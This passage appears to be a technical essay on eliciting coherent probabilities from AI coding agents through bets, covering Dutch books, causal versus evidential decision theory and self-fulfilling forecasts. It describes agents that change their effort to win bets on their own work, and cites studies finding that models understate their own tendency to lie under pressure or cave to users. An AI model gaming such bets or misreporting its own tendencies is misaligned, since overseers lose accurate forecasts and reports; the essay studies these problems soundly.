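It is also unclear whose probability the price measures. Liu and Price would not count the phone that predicts its owner's breakfast as part of him. They make the same point about tennis, where players can challenge a call and have an electronic system rule on it. An assistant that predicts the ruling before it arrives isn't part of the umpiring, because the ruling stands if the two disagree. By this standard, the price measures the belief of a very well-informed onlooker, because the pricing copy isn't part of the agent that moves the database. The copy has all of the agent's information up to noon, but if it predicts that the agent will skip the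 full check and the agent runs it, the agent's decision stands.

Levi could accept this, since he allows probabilities for actions outside one's control. He adds that someone betting on such an action should not let a preference between actions affect the price. If the engineer only wants to know when the database will be ready, it hardly matters whose belief the price reflects. But to find out whether the working agent's own probabilities are coherent, he has to assume that the agent would have named the same prices as its copy.

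The pricing copy may also price the bet as if it would do the work itself. This is probably happening if it offers 88 dollars for the bet but would sell it for 1 dollar. The working copy may find out about the bet, for example through a log that both copies can read. Even if it never sees a particular bet, it may learn from old records that the company always bets on its work, and start guessing which side it is on.

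### A price named before the agent knows its side

Gillies's psychologist hid which side of the bet the person would take, to get an honest price. Rabinowicz uses the same precaution to stop the bet from influencing the action. In what he calls a betting commitment, the agent accepts a price *C* and a stake *S* for a bet on A, and agrees to buy or sell the bet, whichever the other party chooses.

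Buying is worth P(A)*S* − *C* to the agent, and selling is worth *C* − P(A)*S*. If *p* is the probability that it will have to buy, the commitment is worth

*p*(P(A)*S* − *C*) + (1 − *p*)(*C* − P(A)*S*).

Rabinowicz assumes that the agent has no idea which side it will get, so that *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. He then applies a rule proposed by Gärdenfors and Sahlin, which is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Refusing the commitment is worth 0 whatever *p* is. The value of accepting always lies between the value of buying and the value of selling, so its minimum is the lower of the two. The agent is therefore willing to accept only if neither is negative:

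P(A)*S* − *C* ≥ 0 and *C* − P(A)*S* ≥ 0.

The first condition means that *C* can't be more than P(A)*S*, and the second means that it can't be less. So *C* = P(A)*S*, and P(A) = *C*/*S*. For example, an agent with a probability of 0.50 will refuse to commit to a 100-dollar bet at 60 dollars, because it would expect to lose 10 dollars if it had to buy. It will also refuse at 40 dollars, because it would expect to lose 10 dollars if it had to sell. The only price at which it expects no loss from either buying or selling is 50 dollars.

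Having no idea about the side is different from thinking that each side is equally likely. If *p* is known to be one half, the two parts of the formula cancel and the commitment is worth 0 at every price. So if an engineer announces that he will choose the side by tossing a coin, the agent has no reason to work differently, but it also has no reason to name the right price.

The method fails once the agent can guess its side. The value of the commitment equals (2*p* − 1)(P(A)*S* − *C*), so an agent that gives itself a 0.80 chance of having to buy is in the same position as if it had bought a bet 0.60 times as large. In the effort example with a 100-dollar stake, working hard would then raise its expected winnings by 0.60 × 0.40 × 100 = 24 dollars, at a cost of 2 dollars. Hard work is worth the cost whenever *p* is above 0.525. If the agent can choose the price, it will also name a low one,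 because it expects to be the buyer.

An agent could easily guess which side of the bet it will get. An engineer who thinks coding agents are overconfident will usually make them buy bets at their own prices, and an agent may know that engineers think this. Rabinowicz accepts that people normally have some idea which side they will get, and concludes that offering these commitments "is not a promising enterprise" for measuring probabilities of present options.

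The engineer also has to hide which side of the bet the agent is on until the result is in. If he reveals it just after the agent names its price for a 100-dollar bet, the agent can still work hard if it is the buyer or idle if it is the seller. The price that gives the agent the best worst case is then 44 dollars, the price at which it was equally willing to buy or sell, rather than 50.

The derivation also depends on the Gärdenfors–Sahlin rule. An agent following Levi's rule for decisions under uncertainty would refuse even at the right price. At that price, accepting and refusing have the same expected value, and Levi's rule breaks the tie by comparing the worst outcomes. The agent could lose 50 dollars by accepting the commitment and would lose nothing by refusing. A risk-averse agent would refuse for a similar reason, and some models seem to be risk-averse. In another experiment, Barkan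 and colleagues offered models a series of programming jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. As the series went on, many of the large models accepted far fewer jobs, although their stated probabilities of success had fallen much less. With models like these, the engineer should require a price rather than allow a refusal.

Asking for one price at which the model would both buy and sell also rules out a gap between buying and selling prices, which can appear even when effort makes no difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports an experiment in which models gave the lowest price at which they would sell some consumer goods and the highest price at which they would buy them. With neutral wording, every model's selling prices were lower than its buying prices, the opposite of the usual human pattern. A model can't make a mug more valuable by working harder,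 so a gap between its two prices for a bet doesn't prove that the bet would change its effort.

### A price from someone else

A person or model with no part in the work can bet on its outcome without affecting the work. The engineer could show another model the agent's files at noon and ask it to price the bet on finishing. He can test these prices for a Dutch book, but they express the other model's beliefs. Even if they are coherent, the agent's own probabilities of 0.70 for finishing and 0.45 for not finishing still contradict each other.

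An outsider's price may be just as good a forecast as the agent's own. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models predict how often they would do things like lie under pressure or give up a correct answer when a user objected. They then measured how well the predictions correlated with what the models did in different situations. The correlation was 0.04 when a model saw only a description of the situation, and 0.19 when it saw its own record in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the other model's behavior from the same record, reached 0.28.

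When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their self-predictions and their behaviour rose to 0.24. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave a correlation of 0.28. Asking a model about itself mainly lowered its estimate of harmful behaviour, which was about 15 percentage points below its estimate for a generic agent. These correlations are all modest, and they concern general tendencies rather than behaviour on a single task.

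Training doesn't seem to give models an advantage in predicting themselves either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as accurately as their own when they trained on the same data. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models were not consistently better at judging whether their own answers were correct than at judging another model's.

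By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that outside models predicted a model's behaviour better when they were given the model's own explanation of one of its answers than when they were given an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Part of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing first. So an engineer might do best to ask the agent to explain its plan and give the explanation to the outsider who sets the price.

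The outsider must not be able to affect the result. A colleague who has sold a bet that pays if the agent finishes could make money by delaying the approval the agent needs. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) describes work from 2009 on payment schemes that remove the incentive for such actions. With *n* forecasters, such a scheme may cost up to *n* times as much as paying forecasters who have no influence. It is cheaper to choose outsiders who can't touch the server or delay the approval.

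How well each method works also depends on how the agent controls the event.

| Event | Small stake | Secret bet, priced by a copy | Unknown side | Someone else's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague approves the move by 3 pm | Works if pressing the colleague is more trouble than the bet is worth | Works if the pricing copy can't contact the colleague | Works if the agent can't guess its side before 3 pm | Works if the outsider has no influence on the colleague |
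| At 5 pm the agent runs a full check | Fails if the agent will be nearly indifferent at 5 pm | Works if the secret keeps until 5 pm | Works if the agent can't guess its side before it decides | Works best with a record of earlier checks |
| The agent starts copying the largest table now | Price shows only which table the agent prefers | Copy may make the choice itself instead of forecasting it | A slight guess can tip a close decision | Outsider needs the agent's reasoning so far |
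| The agent finishes by 6 pm | Buying price can be right while the selling price is wrong | Both prices can agree but be far too high | A slight guess can change how hard the agent works | Works if the outsider can't help or hinder the move |

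## Bets that count only if a certain action is taken

One problem with a bet on finishing by 6 pm is that the engineer doesn't know how the agent will do the work. He can ask about one method at a time with a called-off bet, which counts only if the agent takes a particular action. Suppose the agent can copy the tables directly from the running server, which is fast but risky, or export them to files first. The buyer of a called-off bet on direct copying pays *C*. He collects *S* if the agent copies directly and finishes on time, loses *C* if it copies directly and finishes late, and gets *C* back if it exports the tables.

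Let *q* be the probability that the agent copies directly. The buyer's expected gain is

*q* × (P(F given direct copying) × *S* − *C*).

This is zero when *C*/*S* equals P(F given direct copying), for any *q* above 0. So if the bet doesn't affect what the agent does, the fair price doesn't depend on which method it is likely to use.

Some people want to make decisions with bets like these. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines one market on Tesla's share price that cancels its bets unless the board fires Elon Musk, and another that cancels them unless he stays. The board would compare the two prices. Dynomight objects that the prices show what traders would expect if they learned the board had fired Musk, which may differ from what firing him would cause. For example, if the chair fired him out of hatred, she might go on to damage Tesla too. The price in the first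 market could then be low even if Musk's replacement would be slightly better at the job.

### Two expectations for one action

The same difference can arise when an agent considers its own actions. Suppose a scheduling program uses the agent's past work to predict each morning whether the agent will copy directly that afternoon. If the program predicts direct copying, it reserves extra network capacity by noon. The agent can't find out whether the capacity has been reserved. Direct copying is worth 12 dollars to the agent with the extra capacity and 2 dollars without it, while exporting is worth 7 dollars either way.

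The agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to copying directly. The scheduler reserves extra capacity on 80 per cent of the days when the agent copies directly and on 30 per cent of the other days, so the overall probability of extra capacity is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40.

| What the agent supposes | Probability of extra capacity | Expected value of direct copying |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that it copies directly | 0.80 | 0.80 × 12 + 0.20 × 2 = 10 |
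| It makes itself copy directly | 0.40 | 0.40 × 12 + 0.60 × 2 = 6 |

The 10 dollars is the conditional expectation, the value the agent expects given that it takes the action. The 6 dollars is the causal expectation, the value it expects from making itself take the action. Copying directly at noon can't change what the scheduler did in the morning, so the probability of extra capacity stays at 0.40.

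Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest conditional expectation, which here is direct copying, at 10 dollars against 7. Causal decision theory compares causal expectations instead, so it recommends exporting, at 7 dollars against 6. Philosophers call cases with this structure Newcomb problems. They have argued about them for decades and, according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), still don't agree which theory is right.

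### Demski's two-step Dutch book

In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (causal decision theory), Abram Demski argues that a bookmaker can guarantee that an agent loses money if the agent decides using causal expectations that differ from its conditional ones. Demski's later version of the argument uses a single contract. The bookmaker sells it to the agent just before the agent chooses an action, and offers to buy it back as the agent chooses.

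In the example, the contract pays the value of the result minus 6 dollars if the agent copies directly, and nothing if it exports. If the agent copies directly and the result is worth 2 dollars, the holder must pay 4 dollars.

| Step | What the contract is worth to the agent | Trade | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.80 | Buys it for 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Choosing | 6 − 6 = 0 if it copies directly; 0 if it exports | Sells it for 0.10 | +0.10 |
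| Total | | | −0.40 |

The agent loses 40 cents whichever method it uses. Before choosing, it treats its coming action like any other event, so it uses the conditional expectation. While choosing, it considers what each action would cause, so it uses the causal expectation. An agent that followed evidential decision theory throughout would copy directly, value the contract at 4 dollars and keep it.

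In general, the contract is worth the probability of the action times the gap between the conditional and causal expectations. If direct copying had a probability of 0.01, the bookmaker could win less than 4 cents. Demski therefore thinks an agent can tolerate a larger gap for an action it is less likely to take. If the conditional expectation is below the causal one, the bookmaker reverses the contract so that it pays the causal expectation minus the value of the result.

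Demski concludes from the later argument that the two expectations should agree for every action with a positive probability, not that evidential decision theory is right. A causal theorist could accept this conclusion by adopting a broader idea of what depends on a choice, in which an accurate prediction of an agent's decision depends on the decision.

### The assumptions and the objections to them

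The argument assumes that the bookmaker knows nothing the agent doesn't, which seems to hold. The bookmaker needs only the numbers 0.2, 10 and 6, which all come from the agent. It wins without knowing which method the agent will use or whether there is extra capacity.

The action must also have a positive probability. An agent that has worked out that it will export the tables gives direct copying a probability of 0, so it won't pay anything for the contract. Demski accepts this but replies that realistic agents are rarely certain what they will do, and a theory of rational choice should give good advice to uncertain agents too. Philosophers who deny that a deciding agent has probabilities for its options could also reject the first trade, though the bookmaker could try to make that trade before the agent starts to deliberate.

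Whether there is a Dutch book depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Some learning systems occasionally take a random action to explore its effects. Suppose the agent always chooses to export, but a random override makes it copy directly one time in five. Suppose also that the scheduler can foresee the overrides. Otherwise they would be unrelated to the extra capacity, and the two expectations would be equal. The agent buys the contract for 50 cents, then chooses to export and sell it back. Four times in five it does so and loses 40 cents. The other time, the override makes it copy directly while it still holds the contract, which is then worth 4 dollars on average, so it gains an average of 3.50 dollars. Its overall average gain is 0.2 × 3.50 − 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.38 dollars, so there is no Dutch book.

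Demski replies that causal decision theory is meant to guide all agents, including those that explore, and that under the theory this agent should still sell the contract if it copied directly. This may count against the theory, but an engineer who traded with the agent itself would not be guaranteed a profit.

The agent may also be uncertain because it expects to learn something before it chooses. If it will copy directly only after good news about the network, the contract will be valuable whenever it copies directly, so the agent won't sell. Demski's set-up excludes this because nothing happens between the trades. One could object that the agent at least learns which action it is taking. Demski answers that the agent is only considering each action, and that if it would sell the contract whatever it learned, it should never have bought it.

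Finally, the argument assumes that buying the contract doesn't change the probability of the action. That assumption failed for ordinary bets on finishing. Demski replies that ordinary Dutch books rely on it too, which doesn't help much here, and that the bookmaker can keep the stakes small. Demski's stronger reply is that the agent's own causal expectation leads it to think the contract is worth nothing while it is choosing, so the contract gives it no reason to copy directly.

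A reader of Demski's first version tested this assumption with an agent that has to take one of two paths. The left path is worth 0 and the right one −10, so the agent almost never goes right unless a cosmic ray has disrupted its circuits, which lowers the value by another 1,000. Its causal expectation for going right is −10, but its conditional expectation is about −1,010. A bookmaker might try to exploit this gap by offering a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without a cosmic ray. But with that bet, going right is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1. That makes it the better choice, so going right is no longer a sign of a malfunction. Demski replied with bets small enough that the left path stays better, though the agent would lose less than a millionth of a unit on them. Even then, an agent that goes right because of a cosmic ray may not be choosing whether to trade, so it could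 escape the loss in the same way as the agent with the random override.

### Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who makes money by predicting a buyer's choice. She offers two closed boxes at 1 dollar each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them believe her predictions are 75 per cent accurate.

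Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with probability 0.25, so he should expect to lose $0.25 (0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25). Under evidential decision theory, he buys nothing. But a causal decision theorist uses the probability that a box contains money before taking his own choice into account. At least one box must contain money, so the probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 0.5. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars, so he buys it.

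Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows he will otherwise buy a box and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

As in Demski's argument, the agent treats a future choice as an ordinary event, then evaluates it differently when making the choice. Unlike the box seller, Demski's bookmaker doesn't have to predict anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller would know no more about their contents than the buyer.

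The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, which weakens any objection from causal theorists that nobody can predict him well enough. At 55 per cent accuracy, she can make an expected profit with any prize between 2 dollars and about 2.22. If the buyer is a deterministic program, she could predict it perfectly from its source code. The buyer could defend himself by tossing a coin to choose the box, which would earn him 50 cents on average if she filled one of them. But causal decision theory always rates at least one of the boxes as highly as the coin toss, and she could empty the boxes if she saw him toss a coin.

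Other replies change the theory. A buyer who chose a complete plan on Monday would see that refusing both offers is better than paying 20 cents, and would avoid the certain loss. But he would still buy a box if there were no Monday offer. A buyer who considered several probability distributions and judged each option by its worst case would decline the boxes. Solomon (*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, 2025) similarly argues that a risk-averse causal theorist can choose the safe option in a closely related problem.

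In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends buying a box. In the version he prefers, an action must look best at the moment of choice, when the agent already has a good idea what it will do. As the buyer leans towards one box, he becomes more confident that it is empty and the other is full, so he starts to favour the other. Declining isn't stable either, because both boxes would then probably be full. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If she can, no choice is stable, though Schwarz thinks that buying nothing still seems better than buying a box.

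In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz gives a similar answer to a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button costs a dollar if a reliable predictor expected it and earns a dollar if she didn't. Afterwards, the agent can take a bet that wins 50 cents if her prediction was right and loses 1.50 if it was wrong. An agent that presses the button and takes the bet loses 50 cents either way. It might do this if it initially believed that she expected it to press. Schwarz replies that the agent should give up this belief as it deliberates. As it leans towards not pressing, it should become confident that she foresaw this, and it can then expect to gain 50 cents by not pressing and taking the bet.

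The same reply blocks Demski's second trade in the scheduler example. As the agent leans towards direct copying, it becomes more confident that there is extra capacity. When it is nearly certain to copy directly, its causal expectation for direct copying has risen from 6 to 10 dollars and the contract is worth 4 dollars, so the agent won't sell it. If the agent leans towards exporting instead, its causal expectation for direct copying falls to 0.30 × 12 + 0.70 × 2 = 5 dollars, so it exports and sells the worthless contract. It loses 40 cents only in this case. The Dutch book therefore works only against an agent that keeps using its earlier probabilities while it chooses.

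Oesterheld and Conitzer call their boxes "a devastating counterexample" to the orthodox form of causal decision theory. They object to a stability requirement like Schwarz's because a theory should also help agents whose random choices are predictable. Evidential decision theory also has similar problems. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructs a sure loss for evidential theorists who forget their earlier awakenings, and the bookmaker needs to know only what they know. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson describes a series of choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse than causal theorists. So an engineer who finds that an agent could lose money in this way has not shown that its theory of choice is worse than the alternative.

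### Asking an AI system for both numbers

An engineer can't assume that a language model uses either theory. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, which suggests that they treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often giving the causal reason that it couldn't affect the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity but never at 100 per cent, which fits neither pattern.

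The engineer can ask the agent for its probability of finishing "given that you copy directly" and its probability of finishing "if you were made to copy directly". These can differ for a good reason. Suppose the server's disks are equally likely to be healthy or worn, and the agent will check them before it chooses a method.

| Method | Chance of finishing, healthy disks | Chance of finishing, worn disks |
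|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Exporting to files | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The agent will copy directly if the disks are healthy and export the tables if they are worn. Before the check, its answers should be:

| Method | Given that you use it | If you were made to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Exporting to files | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A manager who saw only the middle column might order the agent always to copy directly, which would give a 0.65 chance of finishing. Always exporting would give 0.70, and letting the agent check the disks and choose would give 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775.

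The engineer therefore needs the right-hand column to decide which method to impose, and the middle column to check whether the agent's forecasts are coherent. If he used the right-hand column for that check, he could wrongly conclude that the forecasts are incoherent. The agent's overall probability of finishing, 0.775, is higher than both numbers in that column, which would be incoherent if they were conditional probabilities. The overall probability is higher because the agent chooses the method that suits the disks.

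This gap should close once the agent has checked the disks. If they are healthy, both answers for direct copying should be 0.95. Robin Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, makes the same point about markets, where conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect. Some philosophers have tried to reconcile the two decision theories similarly, by assuming that agents know the inner promptings, or "tickles", that lead them to act. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that critics think these attempts fail.

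A gap can also be reasonable when another program has predicted the agent's choice, as the scheduler did, or when the agent would use a method only if something had gone wrong with the agent itself. In either case, the agent should be able to explain how its choice is connected to the result.

A gap without such a connection suggests a mistake that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) found in models that imitate experts. In the paper's example, an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and which holds a frog, and always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that whoever opens a box finds the prize. Without information about where the prize is, the model picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will win, although its real chance is one half. It wrongly treats its own choice as evidence about the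 boxes, as the expert's choice was. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes language models making a similar mistake when they treat text they have just written as evidence about facts they can't observe.

A coding agent could learn this from the records of engineers who had always checked their disks. If it copied directly without checking and still gave itself a 0.95 chance of finishing, it would be overconfident. Both its answers should be 0.65, because its choice no longer depends on the state of the disks.

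The wording of the second question can mislead the agent as well. If the question says someone "made" it copy directly, the agent might infer that this person knew the disks were healthy. The engineer can avoid this by asking it to suppose that a random draw picks the method before anyone checks the disks. He can also test both answers on copies of the agent, in separate practice environments with a realistic mix of healthy and worn disks. He lets some copies choose their method and picks the method at random for the rest. In each group, he counts how many of those that copied directly finished on time. If the share is 95 per cent in the first group and 65 per cent in the second, the agent was right to give two different answers.

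## When stating the forecast changes the result

A forecast can change the result just because someone hears it. Suppose the engineer tells a manager how likely the coding agent thinks it is to finish by 6 pm, and the manager gives the agent more network capacity when that probability is higher. If the agent says 0.30, the manager gives most of the capacity to other jobs, which makes the agent less likely to finish. The agent may also find its forecast in its notes later and plan the afternoon around it. Both effects come from stating the forecast and are separate from any effect of the agent's work.

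Let *p* be the probability the agent reports, and *f*(*p*) the chance of finishing once it has reported *p*. A forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, so it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it.

### One fixed point, several or none

Suppose the manager's reaction makes the agent's chance of finishing *f*(*p*) = 0.30 + 0.50*p* when it reports *p*. A report of 0.30 is too low, because it makes the chance 0.45. The only correct report is the fixed point 0.60, since 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60. The agent can find it by repeatedly replacing its report with the chance that report produces. Starting from 0.30, it moves to 0.45, then 0.525, then 0.5625, halving the distance to 0.60 each time. There can't be a second fixed point, because *f* halves the distance between any two reports but would leave the distance between two fixed points unchanged.

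Now suppose the manager takes the agent off the fast network if its forecast is below 0.50. The agent has a 0.20 chance of finishing if it is taken off and a 0.90 chance if it stays on. Both 0.20 and 0.90 are fixed points, meaning that each is correct if the agent reports it, so forecasting success helps to bring it about. Coherence doesn't determine which one the agent should report, because either can belong to a coherent set of probabilities. An agent that always reported 0.20 would be calibrated, and nobody could tell from its record that 0.90 would have been just as correct.

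An agent can also look confused when there are several fixed points. In one session it might give a probability of 0.90 that it will finish the task, and in another a probability of 0.80 that it won't. Each answer would be correct if the manager heard only that one. A bookmaker who sold the agent both bets at those prices would make a sure profit, but the problem is that the sessions aren't coordinated. The engineer can avoid this by telling every session which forecast the manager will hear.

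*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three fixed points. A newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how the paper assumes readers react, forecasts of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 would all be correct. The middle one is unstable, because a forecast slightly above 0.60 makes the chance of a run a little higher than the forecast, and a forecast slightly below 0.60 makes it a little lower.

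There may also be no fixed point. The coding agent has a 0.50 chance of finishing if it runs the slow full check and a 0.90 chance if it skips the check. Suppose it reads its noon forecast at 5 pm and runs the check if the forecast was at least 0.70, because it then seems to have time to spare. Any forecast of 0.70 or more makes the true chance 0.50, and any lower forecast makes it 0.90, so no noon forecast can be correct.

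This can happen only because *f* jumps. A chance is between 0 and 1, so the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* is 0 and at most 0 when *p* is 1. If *f* has no jumps, the difference must be zero at some *p*, which is then a fixed point. In the example, the difference jumps from +0.20 to −0.20 at 0.70. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result for an *f* without jumps to any finite number of outcomes.

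Randomising can make a correct forecast possible. If the agent tossed a coin to decide whether to run the check whenever the forecast in its notes was exactly 0.70, its chance of finishing would also be 0.70. A less fragile method is to raise the probability of running the check steadily, from 0 at a forecast of 0.65 to 1 at a forecast of 0.75. The fixed point is still 0.70, but the agent can no longer reach it by repeatedly replacing its forecast *p* with the resulting chance of finishing, *f*(*p*). Starting from 0.71, the forecast would move to 0.66, 0.86 and 0.50, and then alternate between 0.90 and 0.50. The agent would have to search instead, trying a higher forecast when *f*(*p*) is above *p* and a lower one when it is below.

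Randomising the report is less useful. If the agent kept its abrupt rule but tossed a coin to choose between reporting 0.69 and 0.70, it would finish 70 per cent of its jobs, which is close to its average forecast. But sorting the jobs by forecast would show that it finished 90 per cent of those marked 0.69 and 50 per cent of those marked 0.70.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a forecaster that is similarly imprecise about its own probabilities. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including the statement that the forecaster's future probability for this same statement will be below 0.5. Conditional on that future probability being exactly 0.5, the forecaster gives the statement a very low probability, because the statement would then be false. Conditional on the future probability only being extremely close to 0.5, it gives the statement a probability of roughly 0.5.

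An agent may have a correct credence even when no probability it reports can be correct. If it has written 0.70 in its notes and knows how it will react to them, it can privately assign a probability of 0.50 to finishing. The stated probability then differs from the credence for a sensible reason, but an engineer who compared the two might think the agent was being dishonest.

### Choosing among fixed points

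An agent with several correct forecasts available could choose the one with the best consequences. Abram Demski has discussed a rule like this, called FixDT (fixed-point decision theory). In the fast network example, the agent would report 0.90 rather than 0.20, assuming that finishing is better.

An ordinary decision can also be seen as a choice between fixed points. If an agent always does what it is certain it will do, then certainty that it will try for the deadline is a fixed point, and so is certainty that it won't. Choosing the better one is then the same as deciding whether to try. This is close to Joyce's view that an intention is partly a self-fulfilling belief.

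The main difficulty is that the agent has to know *f*. Suppose the manager has already taken the agent off the fast network and will ignore its forecast, so the chance of finishing is 0.20 whatever it reports. If the agent wrongly thinks that confidence would help, it will report 0.90, which is wishful thinking. An agent that wrongly thinks confidence would not help can go on making that mistake indefinitely, because if it always reports 0.20, it never sees what would happen if it reported 0.90. To find out, it would have to report some forecasts that it believes are false.

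The rule also makes a forecaster a decision maker. If the manager has a more urgent use for the fast network, 0.20 is the better fixed point for the company. Oesterheld and colleagues think that forecasting systems ideally would not consider how to influence the world, but that if they do, they should choose good fixed points over bad ones. FixDT cannot select a forecast when there is no fixed point, as with the abrupt rule about the check.

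### Caie's argument for incoherent credences

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) considers a harder case, in which a person's credence in a claim affects whether the claim is true, even if she never states that credence. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) illustrates the problem with Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so she knows she will be promoted if and only if her credence in being promoted is below 0.5.

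Caie proposes judging each set of credences by how accurate it would be if Alice had it. The table measures this accuracy by adding the squared errors of two credences.

| Credence in promotion | Credence in no promotion | Result | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Promoted | 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Not promoted | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Not promoted | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
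| 0.50 | 1 | Not promoted | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The best coherent pair of credences is 0.50 in promotion and 0.50 in no promotion, with an error of 0.50. The incoherent pair of 0.50 and 1 has half that error. If Alice's credence in promotion is 0.50, she won't be promoted, so her credence of 1 in no promotion is exactly right.

This is consistent with the earlier result that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a smaller squared error in every outcome, because that result compares errors within the same outcome. For 0.50 and 1, that coherent set is 0.25 and 0.75. Its error is 0.125 instead of 0.25 if Alice isn't promoted, and 1.125 instead of 1.25 if she is. But if she lowered her credence in promotion to 0.25, she would be promoted, and her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. The usual argument for coherence assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on her credences.

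In the betting version, Alice bets at her credences, and the bookmaker knows her credences and the boss's rule. If her credence in promotion is 0.50 or more, he sells her a one-dollar bet on promotion, which she loses. If it is lower, he buys the bet from her, and she has to pay out. Either way she loses at least 50 cents. If her credence in not being promoted is also 0.50, she can lose another 50 cents on a bet about that. If it is 1 instead, the second bet costs a dollar and pays a dollar, so her average loss on the two bets is 25 cents instead of 50.

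The incoherent pair does better only on average. A bookmaker who puts his whole stake on Alice's worst bet wins 50 cents per dollar against either pair. The linear program used to test the coding agent ranks the coherent pair higher, with a guaranteed loss of 0 compared with 0.25 for the incoherent pair. It treats both results as possible whatever Alice believes, so it detects contradictions between her credences but doesn't account for the boss's rule.

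Campbell-Moore replies that Caie's standard has consequences much odder than incoherence. Suppose a claim is true exactly if Alice's credence in it is above −0.25 and below 0.5. If negative credences are allowed, the most accurate one is −0.25, which makes the claim false with a squared error of only 0.0625. The standard can also require different credences in two logically equivalent statements. It would have Alice give 0.50 to "I will be promoted" and 0 to "I will be promoted or 1 = 2", because both are false when her credence in the first is 0.50.

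The standard also depends on how one measures error. Campbell-Moore constructs a claim that is true if one's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and one's credence in its opposite is at least 0.2. The claim is true whether these two credences are 0.5 and 0 or 0.6 and 0.2. The absolute errors add up to 0.5 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, but the squared errors add up to 0.25 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Since the average loss on one-dollar bets is the average absolute error, minimising betting losses and minimising squared errors can require different credences.

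Campbell-Moore would instead have Alice ask which credences look most accurate given the ones she has now. On this view, credences should fit the world, and making the world fit a credence doesn't make that credence any better. If Alice's current credence in promotion is 0.30, she knows she will be promoted, so a credence of 1 looks best. Once she has that credence, she knows she won't be promoted, so 0 looks best. A weakness of this reply is that no single number is stable. Campbell-Moore explores whether a range or a set of probabilities could be stable instead, and Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues for suspending judgment.

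Campbell-Moore says Alice shouldn't use her credences as her betting prices. If her credence in promotion is 0, she knows she will be promoted, so she should be willing to pay up to a dollar for a one-dollar bet on it. Whether she is promoted depends on her credence, not her betting price, so she can avoid the sure loss.

Caie's later paper *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism* gives another reason for caution about the premise. It examines the general view that people should have whatever credences they expect to be best for accuracy or a similar goal. Caie argues that in many cases where some credences are clearly more reasonable than others, this view permits all of them, forbids all of them or can't assess them. So unless a case is as peculiar as Alice's, the fact that an agent's forecasts affect the result gives an engineer little reason to excuse its incoherent answers. Even in a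 case like hers, a manager could do little with probabilities of 0.50 and 1 for two events when exactly one of them will happen.

### Rewards for accurate forecasts

Companies and developers might hope to get correct forecasts by rewarding accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a reward under which a forecaster does best to report its true credence, provided it can't affect the event. The Brier score is one such rule. If the agent reports *p* and the true chance is *q*, its expected penalty is

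(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

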